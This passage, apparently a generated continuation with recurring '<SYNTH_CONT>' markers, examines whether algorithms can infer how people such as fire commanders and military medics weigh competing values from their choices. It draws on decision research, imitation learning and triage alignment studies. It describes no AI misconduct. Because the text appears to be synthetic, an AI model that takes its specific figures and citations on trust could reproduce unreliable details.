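If all three are true, and there are enough demonstrations, the algorithm should recover the weights of real experts. The first is true of the simulated fire but not of the road network. The fire experiment provides no evidence for the other two, because its demonstrators followed the same choice rule that the learner assumed and had no reasons for acting except the two scores.

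### How fire commanders choose

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about incidents that had tested them. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back over it to find decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else, and asked how the officer had chosen what to do. They found 156 decision points in 32 incidents. Three of the incidents were stages of one fire at an oil pumping station, which took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen.

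| How the officer arrived at the action | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 |

Officers made 127 of the 156 decisions by recognition, and 114 of those took less than a minute. They compared options in only 18 cases, and even then on one or a few factors, such as how long each option would take and how risky it was.

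Most of the time, the officers didn't feel that they were deciding anything. In an account of this research published by the USDA Forest Service, the firefighters say that they simply followed procedures. According to the account, they quickly thought of one option, checked whether it seemed viable, and went ahead. The resulting theory is called the recognition-primed decision model. Its most important claim, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, on Gary Klein's website, is that the first option experienced people consider can be a plausible one.

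The evidence has obvious weaknesses. The officers described their thinking after the fact, in a few cases more than five years later, and might not remember a comparison that took two seconds. The interviewers had to infer many of the decision points. Officers usually couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked about options that a novice might foolishly consider, and sometimes suggested the options themselves. No one formally checked whether two people would code an interview the same way. However, the interviewers looked for deliberate comparison first and accepted other descriptions only when they couldn't find it, so any bias from their questions was probably towards reporting more deliberation.

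This doesn't refute the second premise on its own. A simulated firefighter doesn't deliberate at the fire either, because it computed its policy beforehand and only has to look up the action for the current state. Years of experience might do something similar for a person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast intuitions drive most moral judgements, but still think a weighted sum can represent the resulting decisions. So the question is whether commanders' choices fit one set of weights, however they arrive at them. Klein and colleagues didn't test this, but their findings give three reasons to doubt it.

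People who take the first workable option may reveal their training more than their values. Suppose two commanders would both accept any plan that scores at least 0.1 on both professionalism and proximity. Assess-first, contain-first and rescue-first all pass. The first commander comes from a brigade that drills containment, so he thinks of contain-first and does it. The second comes from a brigade that drills assessment and does assess-first. A learner that assumes both commanders compared all three plans will infer a weight on professionalism between 0.53 and 0.85 for the first, and above 0.85 for the second. But the commanders have the same standards and differ only in which plan they think of first. The drills may express what each brigade values, but in that case the weights describe the brigades rather than the individual commanders.

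Recognition can also depend on what happened earlier. The officer with the "sixth sense" had led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the heart of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, so he backed off and tried again. He noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. The real fire was in the basement. Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together. The simulated fire has no variable for whether the water is working, so a learner would see only a firefighter who abandoned a fire that looked manageable.

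The pumping station is the most worrying case. Recognition accounts for 87% of decisions in the other incidents but only 45% there, where officers often discussed what to do as a group. A learned reward is most useful in unfamiliar circumstances, which is also where commanders stop choosing in their usual way. Weights fitted to a hundred house fires might still be right at a pumping station, but we couldn't tell from the house fires.

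### Human and machine demonstrations

Robotics researchers have compared human and machine demonstrations directly. The main studies date from 2021, so their success rates are outdated, and they test physical skills that involve no conflict of values. They are still useful here because they show what can happen when researchers develop a method on synthetic experts and then apply it to human data.

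Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robot arms on both kinds of data in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. The table shows how often three methods succeeded. The first, plain copying, is behavioural cloning, and the second adds a memory of recent steps. The third, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), uses recorded rewards to work out which recorded actions were worth taking.

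| Task and source of demonstrations | Copying | Copying with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can, machine | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| Move a can, one skilled person | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% |
| Move a can, six people | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% |
| Hand over a hammer with two arms, six people | 11.3% | 65.3% | 2.6% |

BCQ performs best of the three methods on synthetic demonstrations but worst on human ones, so a researcher who had tested only on synthetic data would have chosen the wrong method.

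A mixture of good and bad attempts doesn't explain the reversal, though it makes the comparison imperfect. The machine's demonstrations came from a program at different stages of its training, so they varied in quality, and BCQ is designed to tell good attempts from bad. But the six people also differed in skill. When Mandlekar and colleagues combined the two best and two worst operators' demonstrations of the can task, BCQ succeeded 48% of the time and plain copying 76%.

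Memory helped a great deal on the hammer task. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that what people do may depend on their past actions as well as what they observe at the moment. This fits the example of the officer in the house with the basement fire. But the simulated firefighters and the learner that infers their weights both use only the current state.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found other reversals when they trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert rather than the learner, and the learner's reward rises with $D$. The best reward formula was $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ with machine demonstrations and $-\ln(1-D)$ with human ones. In theory, the first sets no limit on the penalty for going where the expert never goes, while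 the second keeps it finite. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the milder penalty helps with human demonstrations because a learner may be unable to match human behaviour exactly. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually improved performance with machine demonstrations and hurt it with human ones.

Orsini and colleagues had human demonstrations for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and they warn against drawing general conclusions from them. Part of the difference may also arise because people could stop when they thought they had finished while recording demonstrations, but the learner always had to continue for 200 steps.

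Simulated tests remain common. *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to produce additional synthetic demonstrations, because expert ones can be difficult to collect. On Hopper, one of the simulated tasks used to evaluate the method, it scores 3441, 89 more than the best earlier method. Given the reversals of 2021, a lead of less than 3% in a simulation is weak evidence about which method would do better with people.

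### Simulated partners

If programs act differently from people, one remedy is to build a program that acts more like them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. Some agents trained only with copies of themselves or with other agents, while another trained with a program that imitated recorded human players.

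The agents trained without human data did very well with each other and badly with a simulated human. In one kitchen they acted as if everybody would go round the counter in the same direction, and kept colliding with partners who didn't. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 real people to play with the agents. The agent trained on human data did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The tests with the simulated human had correctly predicted which approach would win but had overstated the margin. Carroll and colleagues think this is because real people learn to keep out of the way of a partner that doesn't adapt.

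*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared simulated players with the people they were cloned from, and found that the clones' play covers only part of the range of human play. Tests against clones therefore can't give a complete comparison of methods.

But partners made without any human data can work well if they are varied enough. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to cope with partners that coordinate in deliberately different ways. In a user study in one kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) generates partners from either simulated agents or recordings of human players, and includes a study with real players.

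This is encouraging for building helpful machines, but it provides little evidence about learning values. Everyone in Overcooked wants to deliver soup, so there are no weights on competing values to infer, and an agent can be an excellent partner if it knows where people are likely to walk.

### How wrong the model of the person can be

A model of a fire commander is unlikely to be perfect. Hong and colleagues study how much such imperfections matter, and they report a bad result and a good one. The bad result is that the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when a person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model. But their construction requires changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

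The good result sets a limit on the error. For a single weight $w$, it says

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde w-w^*)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the average squared difference between the inferred weight $\tilde w$ and the true one $w^*$. On the right, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the person's behaviour $\pi^*$ is from what the model $\tilde\pi$ predicts at the true weight, and $c$ measures how strongly the choice probabilities respond to the weight. The result requires a condition that rules out erratic responses. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must not make them switch to vanilla.

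This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's conclusion about mild errors in the model, but the two are compatible because Hong and colleagues add a condition that excludes the worst cases.

Even with a limit on the error, the closer of two models can give the worse weight. The firefighter with a weight of 0.80 on professionalism and a sharpness of 5 picks assess-first over rescue-first 69% of the time. A learner that assumes a sharpness of 10 has a model that is 0.059 away from the real behaviour by this measure, and it infers a weight of 0.72. A learner that assumes 2.3 has a model only 0.020 away, but it infers a weight of about 1. The closer model does worse because its predictions hardly change with the weight (its $c$ is small), so the weight has to move a long way to make up for a small error. A brigade therefore can't choose between models of its firefighters only by checking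 which one is closer to their behaviour.

Hong and colleagues also tested real behaviour, in a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one program to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human. As they mixed more of its behaviour into the learner's model, the inferred reward steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the reward was a single number, the position of the pad, so nobody had to weigh one aim against another.

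Some errors in the model do more harm than others. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person is irrational with learners that assume ordinary noisy choice. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off, and a learner that assumes noisy choice concludes that the two rewards must be nearly equal.

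The same thing can happen in the simulated fire. A firefighter who looks only one step ahead, with a weight of 0.6 on professionalism, starts by evacuating someone, because that scores 0.64 against 0.56 for containing the fire. A learner may assume that the firefighter compared three full plans and chose rescue-first over contain-first and assess-first. It will then infer a weight below 0.53. If the short-sighted firefighter's weight is 0.8, the best single step is to assess, and the learner will infer a weight above 0.85, so in both cases the inferred weight is more extreme than the true one.

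*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in theory that some of these errors are tolerable. If an expert is slightly mistaken about their goal, or noisier than the learner assumes, the learned reward still works in new environments about as well as the expert does, up to the usual learning error. But the result requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. Such a reward may not exist for a commander whose habits come from drills, since each drill could favour a different value. The result also doesn't cover experts who choose without any noise, like the drivers in Shanghai.

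Another problem is that trainees change as they practise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human error assume a person's way of acting stays fixed. It studies a demonstrator who is still learning, which is the normal case in a training simulator. A recruit who starts to assess the building more often may have come to value professionalism more, or may have only just found out what assessing does.

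A more practical approach is to measure how people choose before trying to infer what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, and training a system to work back from behaviour to reward. A brigade could ask firefighters to handle twenty simulated fires while prioritising procedure well above speed, and twenty more with those priorities reversed. The learner would then have real human behaviour paired with a known reward, which none of the four sources provides by itself. My only doubt is that firefighters following an instruction may stop and compare options they would normally never think about.

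### Reasons that are not on the list

Even if a model of choice is exactly right, it can give the wrong weights when people act for reasons that the scores leave out. Using the scores therefore means assuming that they cover those reasons. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) drops the usual requirement that the learner be able to represent the expert's behaviour, which it calls impractical, but it keeps a similar assumption, that the true reward is among those the learner considers.

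Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their agents choose by the listed values and may consider other needs and goals only to break ties. Real commanders also had to consider things that the simulated fire leaves out, such as crowds and neighboring buildings. One remembered a billboard that had fallen off a burning building, saw another near the roof of the building in front of him, and ordered the crowd back. At a chemical plant, a commander found runoff seeping into the basement next door and creating a new fire hazard, so he called for more crews.

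Osman and colleagues define proximity as including sensitivity to a fire's effect on the local community, which surely covers the neighbours' basement. But the scores for proximity depend only on the firefighter's action, the fire, the people inside and a few facts about the equipment and the firefighter. If a commander protects the building next door, the learner therefore has no way to count this as acting on proximity, even though it fits the brigade's understanding of the value.

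The robotics studies contain a small example of the same problem. Orsini and colleagues note that the written reward is highest when the door is fully open, but the people who opened it may have stopped slightly before that point. They probably thought the door was open enough.

A reason missing from the learner's model can shift the weights it infers without leaving any sign in the data. Suppose a firefighter weighs professionalism and proximity equally, but also dislikes getting hurt and subtracts 0.1 for every injury. On the two listed values alone, rescue-first is worth 0.61 and assess-first about 0.48. Rescue-first causes two injuries, which lower its value to 0.41, so the firefighter chooses assess-first. The learner then infers a weight on professionalism above 0.64, although the true weight is 0.5.

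In this case a second fire would expose the mistake. If the equipment is ready from the start, the same rescue-first sequence injures nobody, while its scores barely change (0.49 and 0.74). A firefighter who really gives professionalism a weight above about 0.65 will still assess first, while one who was avoiding injuries will switch to rescuing first. Somebody has to suspect the missing reason before the test can be set up, and interviews like those with the fire commanders are a good way to find out which reasons to suspect.

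## What real people's choices in simulated emergencies show

Before a fire brigade uses a simulator to learn how firefighters weigh professionalism against proximity, it needs to know whether a program can infer people's priorities from what they do in the simulator, and whether they would do the same at a real fire, where they would be in danger. Osman and colleagues had not tried their training on real recruits when they published it, so the evidence comes from other settings, mainly students searching a virtual town for gunmen and military medics deciding whom to treat.

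### Health against time

Two University of Michigan studies used a task similar to the simulated fire. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 12 engineering students. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes two later experiments on the same task with 54 students.

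Each student plays a soldier who searches 40 sites. Before each site, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside, and a computer recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured robot ahead. The robot takes about 15 seconds to arrive, but a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. The player has to trade health against time, and the computer estimates the weight $w$ that the player puts on health, which leaves $1-w$ for time.

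The method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a probability for every possible weight. After each choice, it raises the probability of the weights that predicted the choice and lowers the others. The difficulty is that players may follow a recommendation simply because they trust it. The model therefore assumes that a player follows it with probability $t$, their current level of trust, and otherwise decides for themselves by the same kind of noisy rule as the simulated firefighters:

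$$P(\text{follow})=t+(1-t)\,q(w)$$

Here $q(w)$ is the probability that somebody with weight $w$ would have picked the recommended action anyway.

Suppose trust is 0.7 and the computer recommends the robot. Without the recommendation, a cautious player would have sent the robot with probability 0.9 and a hurried player with probability 0.3. With it, those probabilities rise to 0.97 and 0.79, so an acceptance favours the cautious explanation by a factor of only 1.2. A refusal has a probability of 0.03 for the cautious player and 0.21 for the hurried one, so it favours the hurried explanation by a factor of 7, which is enough to outweigh nine acceptances.

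In Bhat and Shi's first experiment, players followed about 36 of 40 recommendations. With the numbers above, the four refusals would provide about as much evidence as the 36 acceptances combined. A computer whose advice suits people therefore learns slowly, because they have few reasons to refuse it.

The drone's reports help narrow down a player's weight, because the chance of a gunman changes how high $w$ must be for the robot to be worth the wait. Suppose that, on the researchers' scales, an injury is ten times as bad as waiting for the robot. The robot is then worth the wait at a 30% chance of a gunman if $w$ is above 0.25, but at a 5% chance only if $w$ is above about 0.67. A player who sends the robot at 30% but not at 5% probably has a weight between these.

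Bhat and Shi compared three versions of the computer. The first kept fixed weights and learned nothing. The second learned the player's weights and used them to predict what the player would do, but still based its advice on its own weights. The third adopted the player's weights as its own. Learning started from an estimate based on earlier players in one experiment, and with every weight equally likely in the other.

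| | Fixed weights, no learning | Learns, keeps its own weights | Adopts the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1), start from earlier players | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Average trust, all weights equally likely at the start | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

Adopting the learned weights clearly increased trust when the computer started with no information, as it had with the 12 engineering students. It made no difference when the computer started from earlier players' data. In that experiment, players were less willing to rely on the adapting version than on the one that learned nothing (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi suspect that the adapting version's changing advice made it harder to predict.

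Students trusted the version without learning much more in one experiment than in the other. Different students took part, but the most likely reason is that its fixed weights were better. In the study of 12 students, the fixed weights came from the starting estimate, and they probably did here too. If so, students trusted advice based on the average student's priorities as much as advice based on their own. Bhat and Shi note that their players were fairly homogeneous and that most people lean towards saving health.

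The rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that the computer correctly inferred how players differ. Before each mission, players moved a slider to show how they weighed health against time. Comparing the slider settings with the inferred weights would be a more direct check, but Bhat and Shi do not report how well the two matched. They used the slider to score the team's performance, which did not differ significantly between the versions.

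### Three groups of train travellers

In their study of Swiss train travellers, who made nine separate choices each, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues made a check of this kind. They knew each traveller's income and reason for travelling, but kept this information out of the training. When they sorted the travellers into three groups by their choices, the groups differed in plausible ways:

| Group | People | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | On business | Shopping | Household income |
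|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 6% | 9% | $75,090 |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 23% | 3% | $84,128 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 3% | 16% | $69,294 |
| Everyone | 388 | | 9% | 8% | $76,508 |

Business travellers are likely to care about time, since their employer often pays. About 20 of the roughly 35 in the study were in the time group, which contained less than a quarter of all the travellers. This is the study's best sign that the weights reflect something real about people. The result for shoppers is much weaker. They were nearly twice as common in the cost group as in the whole sample, but that means about six people instead of the expected three.

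The background information matters because the choices alone are poor evidence for the groups. Going from one set of weights to three improved the predictions by only about a third of a choice per person, and some improvement is inevitable when a program assigns each person to whichever group best fits their nine choices. The data also didn't determine the number of groups. The program always used as many as it was allowed, up to 12, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues picked three as a good compromise, although their own combined measure of accuracy and distinctness was best with two.

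The weights also depend on how the researchers defined each value. Their definition of comfort leaves out crowding, for instance, so a traveller who hates crowded carriages can't express that preference. And the travellers only said which connection they would choose; no one observed which one they actually took.

### Triage without a right answer

Medical triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, raises conflicts much closer to those at a fire. In 2022, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme to build decision-making software for such situations. Conventional tests of AI compare its answers with answers that people agree on, but in difficult triage cases people may not agree (DARPA, 2022).

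One solution is to ask what would be right *for someone with particular priorities*. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists. Each tests one of six attributes:

- Protocol focus: sticking to the rules, even when this seems to waste time.
- Fairness: treating people alike, whatever their group or past actions.
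- Risk aversion: preferring outcomes that vary less.
- Continuing care: staying with current patients.
- Moral desert: favouring patients who have behaved better.
- Utilitarianism: doing the most good for the group as a whole.

The writers labelled each answer as high or low on the attribute. A program gets a target, such as high fairness, and its accuracy is the share of scenarios in which it picks the answer whose label matches the target. The same answer can therefore be correct for one target and wrong for another.

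Hu and colleagues tested four small language models, all long outdated. Without instructions, the best one matched the target about half the time. When the researchers described the attribute in the prompt and combined ten answers, it matched high targets 83% of the time and low targets 86% of the time. Five answers came from a prompt for the high end of the attribute and five from a prompt for the low end. Answers from the prompt opposite to the target counted as votes against a choice. *ALIGN* (2025) describes later software that uses the same scenarios. In one case, a model treats a badly injured thief, but with a prompt for high moral desert it switches to the person who tried to stop the thief.

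These results show how well a model follows a description of a priority, but not whether medics have such priorities, because no medics answered the questions. The people who wrote the scenarios chose the correct answers, and at least one other researcher checked each label.

Some labels are also less straightforward than they seem. In one scenario, six casualties arrive and the medic has an inexperienced assistant. The two can treat all six together, giving everyone a moderate chance of survival, or split up, giving the medic's three patients a high chance and the assistant's three a low one. Splitting up is labeled as *high* risk aversion, which makes sense for the total number of survivors. If the moderate, high and low chances are 50%, 90% and 10%, both plans save three people on average, but the total has a standard deviation of 1.2 when they treat everyone together and 0.7 when they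 split up. However, a medic might treat everyone together because giving all six the same chance seems fairer, and the label would then record low risk aversion instead of fairness.

### Comparing patterns of choice

Another approach starts with real decision-makers and measures how closely a program resembles each one. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of such work for In the Moment. The work focuses on two attributes, called volume of life (saving as many people as possible) and quality of life (favouring patients who are likely to function well afterwards).

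Each participant answers a series of triage questions. Instead of reducing the answers to an average, the researchers turn them into a probability distribution, which also shows how much the person varies. They do the same for the AI and compare the two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$JSD(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

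The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, at most 1. As a simplified example, suppose every question offers two patients, and a medic picks the likelier survivor 80% of the time. An AI that does so 80% of the time has a divergence of 0 from the medic. The divergence is 0.07 if the AI picks that patient half the time and 0.28 if it does so 20% of the time.

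This measure is appealing because nobody has to decide which patient was the right one, but it ignores which cases produced which choices. Suppose the medic makes an exception in two cases out of ten, both involving children. An AI that makes exceptions in two other cases gets a perfect score, even though it disagrees with the medic in four of the ten cases.

In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, how closely a person's pattern matched the AI's did not significantly predict their trust in it, for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues thought that about 12 questions per attribute were too few and that participants had lacked the information to apply their priorities confidently. Their next study therefore displayed a severity score for each patient's injuries. It also cut the scenarios to six questions. This time, a closer match predicted trust and willingness to delegate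 for volume of life but not for quality of life.

The researchers then re-estimated each participant's priorities using data from a separate group of people, who had answered both simple trade-off questions and the realistic scenarios. This data showed how people with a given priority tend to respond to each scenario. With the new estimates, a closer match predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

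This is a sensible way to measure priorities because it replaces an assumed link between priorities and choices with an observed one, which a brigade would need for its firefighters. But the researchers applied it to the study they had already analysed, after the original scoring had failed for quality of life. The improvement needs to be confirmed with new participants before anyone relies on it.

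Six questions are also far fewer than the 30 to 50 that Cohn and colleagues estimated an accurate profile takes. If each question were a choice between two patients, a medic who picks the more survivable one 80% of the time would do so at least four times out of six in 90% of tests, but a medic with no preference would also do so in 34% of tests. The population data help to interpret each answer, but they can't remove this much chance from one person's results.

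### What medics prefer

The programme's most striking results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They recruited 75 military participants, most of them combat medics, and report results for up to 64. The four attributes are merit focus (whether the patient's moral responsibility for the situation matters), affiliation focus (whether it matters if the patient is from the medic's own unit), personal safety, and the choice between searching for more casualties and staying with the current ones.

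Participants first answered questions that measured these attributes. They then saw decisions by several AI systems, some set to resemble them and some not, and rated their trust in each. They tended to trust an AI more when it matched them more closely, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between an AI matched to them and a baseline AI, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

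These two results are compatible. Trust ratings vary for many reasons, including how generous a person is with high ratings, and asking people to choose directly between two systems removes most of those differences. Kitware, one of the companies that built the AI systems, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that 85% was also the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60%.

The comparison with a baseline AI has the same weakness as the Michigan studies. If most medics have similar priorities, they might choose an AI set to the average medic nearly as often as one matched to them individually. This is more plausible because McVay and colleagues report that the matched and baseline systems differed by more than the participants' scores varied. A better test would let each medic choose between an AI matched to them and one matched to the group's average. If medics still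 usually chose the personal match, the questions would have measured something specific to each medic.

The type of participant also matters. Shortland, Cohn and colleagues ran a pilot study of simulated triage with 263 civilians who had no medical training, to see how trust forms without expertise. That suits their purpose, but a brigade that wants to know how experienced officers weigh two values can't substitute beginners, who may not recognise the conflict.

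### Are two values enough?

Researchers within a single programme kept changing the list of attributes, and used more than a dozen labels for one kind of decision. Hu and colleagues chose their six from earlier research and from interviews with triage experts. Cohn and colleagues began with three others, which they chose in consultation with a retired military surgeon: willingness to deny care, quality of life and mission success. They then tried maximisation, orthodoxy and sacred values before settling on their two. McVay and colleagues used four, only some of which resemble earlier ones.

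Triage experts therefore seem to care about many things, and researchers select a few that they can measure. The same is probably true of fire crews. Catalan firefighters helped Osman and colleagues identify professionalism and proximity as two values that often conflict, but that does not mean these two cover everything that matters in a rescue.

Two of McVay and colleagues' attributes point to likely gaps in the simulated fire. Medics differ in how much they prioritise their own safety, which the programme measures separately, but the simulation's scores ignore every injury short of incapacitation. Medics also choose between searching for more casualties and staying with known ones. Firefighters would face a similar choice in a building where nobody knows how many people are inside, but the simulated firefighter always knows the number.

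Osman and colleagues mention other conflicts, such as having to follow an order that contradicts one's moral judgement. Their list of possible values includes teamwork, which a simulation with one firefighter can't represent.

Even so, adding every plausible value would require too many questions. If each value takes 30 to 50 questions to measure, four values take 120 to 200, and real experts, unlike programs, lose patience. It seems better to start with two or three values, let people explain their choices afterwards, and add a value when the same unlisted reason keeps coming up. The Catalan brigade's trainees already discuss scenarios with conflicting values in the classroom, which would be a suitable setting for this.

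### From the simulator to the field

Even a perfect measurement of someone's priorities in a simulator might not apply outside it. In the Michigan task, an injury took away points, but the player really had to wait for the robot. Sending it to all 40 sites would have added ten minutes to the mission. A simulator can easily reproduce the boredom of a delay but not the fear of being shot, so players may take more risks than they would in a real town. Others may be more careful than usual because researchers are watching.

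Experiments on moral choices suggest that what people say they would do can differ greatly from what they actually do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. The participants didn't know that the shock was fake. Of those who faced the mice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would.

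If we treat each group as a single noisy chooser with the same sharpness, 66% corresponds to a difference of 0.66 between the two options and 84% to a difference of 1.66. A learner trained on the imagined choices would therefore underestimate the preference by a factor of 2.5. We could correct for a shift that was the same for everybody, but people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice. This is a more serious problem for a training officer, who needs to know about a particular recruit. The answers may have failed to predict behavior partly because each participant faced the mice only once, and a single choice is a noisy measure of anyone's priorities.

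Virtual reality seems to change people's choices too. *Virtual Morality* (Francis et al., 2016) used a dilemma in which pushing one person off a footbridge saves several others. People were more willing to sacrifice the one person when acting in virtual reality than when judging a written version, and their heart rates rose. A more immersive simulator may therefore give different answers from a questionnaire, but the study doesn't show which is closer to what people would do on a real bridge.

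McVay and colleagues report a more encouraging result for triage, that medics' answers to written questions predicted their behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat. They give no effect sizes, so the prediction could be strong or barely better than chance. Researchers in Britain used the programme's methods with military medics in October 2025, first on desktop computers and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the trial but gives no results.

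This kind of check is also limited because nobody dies in either written questions or virtual reality. A medic could make the same choices in both and still act differently when a real patient is bleeding.

Stress is a likely reason for such a change. Osman and colleagues describe a gap between knowing and doing, in which firefighters understand a value but fail to act on it under pressure. They note that stress can narrow what people perceive and lead to emotional decisions. They therefore want to train values in a simulator, and cite good evidence that simulation improves technical skills and decision-making in surgery and aviation. But the same gap makes it harder to infer values. If a recruit puts procedure first in a calm simulation but rushes in at a real fire, the simulation may have measured the recruit's values correctly and still be a poor guide to their actions.

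A brigade could investigate this during the live drills its firefighters already do, by giving the same people comparable choices on a screen and in a training building with heat and smoke. By the earlier rough estimate for simulated firefighters, ten drills would give a standard error of about 0.28 for one person's weight on professionalism, which is too large to be useful. With 50 firefighters doing ten drills each, the error in the average weight would be about 0.04, small enough to detect a moderate shift between the screen and the building. Checking whether the simulator ranks individual firefighters correctly would take many more drills per person, and even then no one would really be trapped inside.
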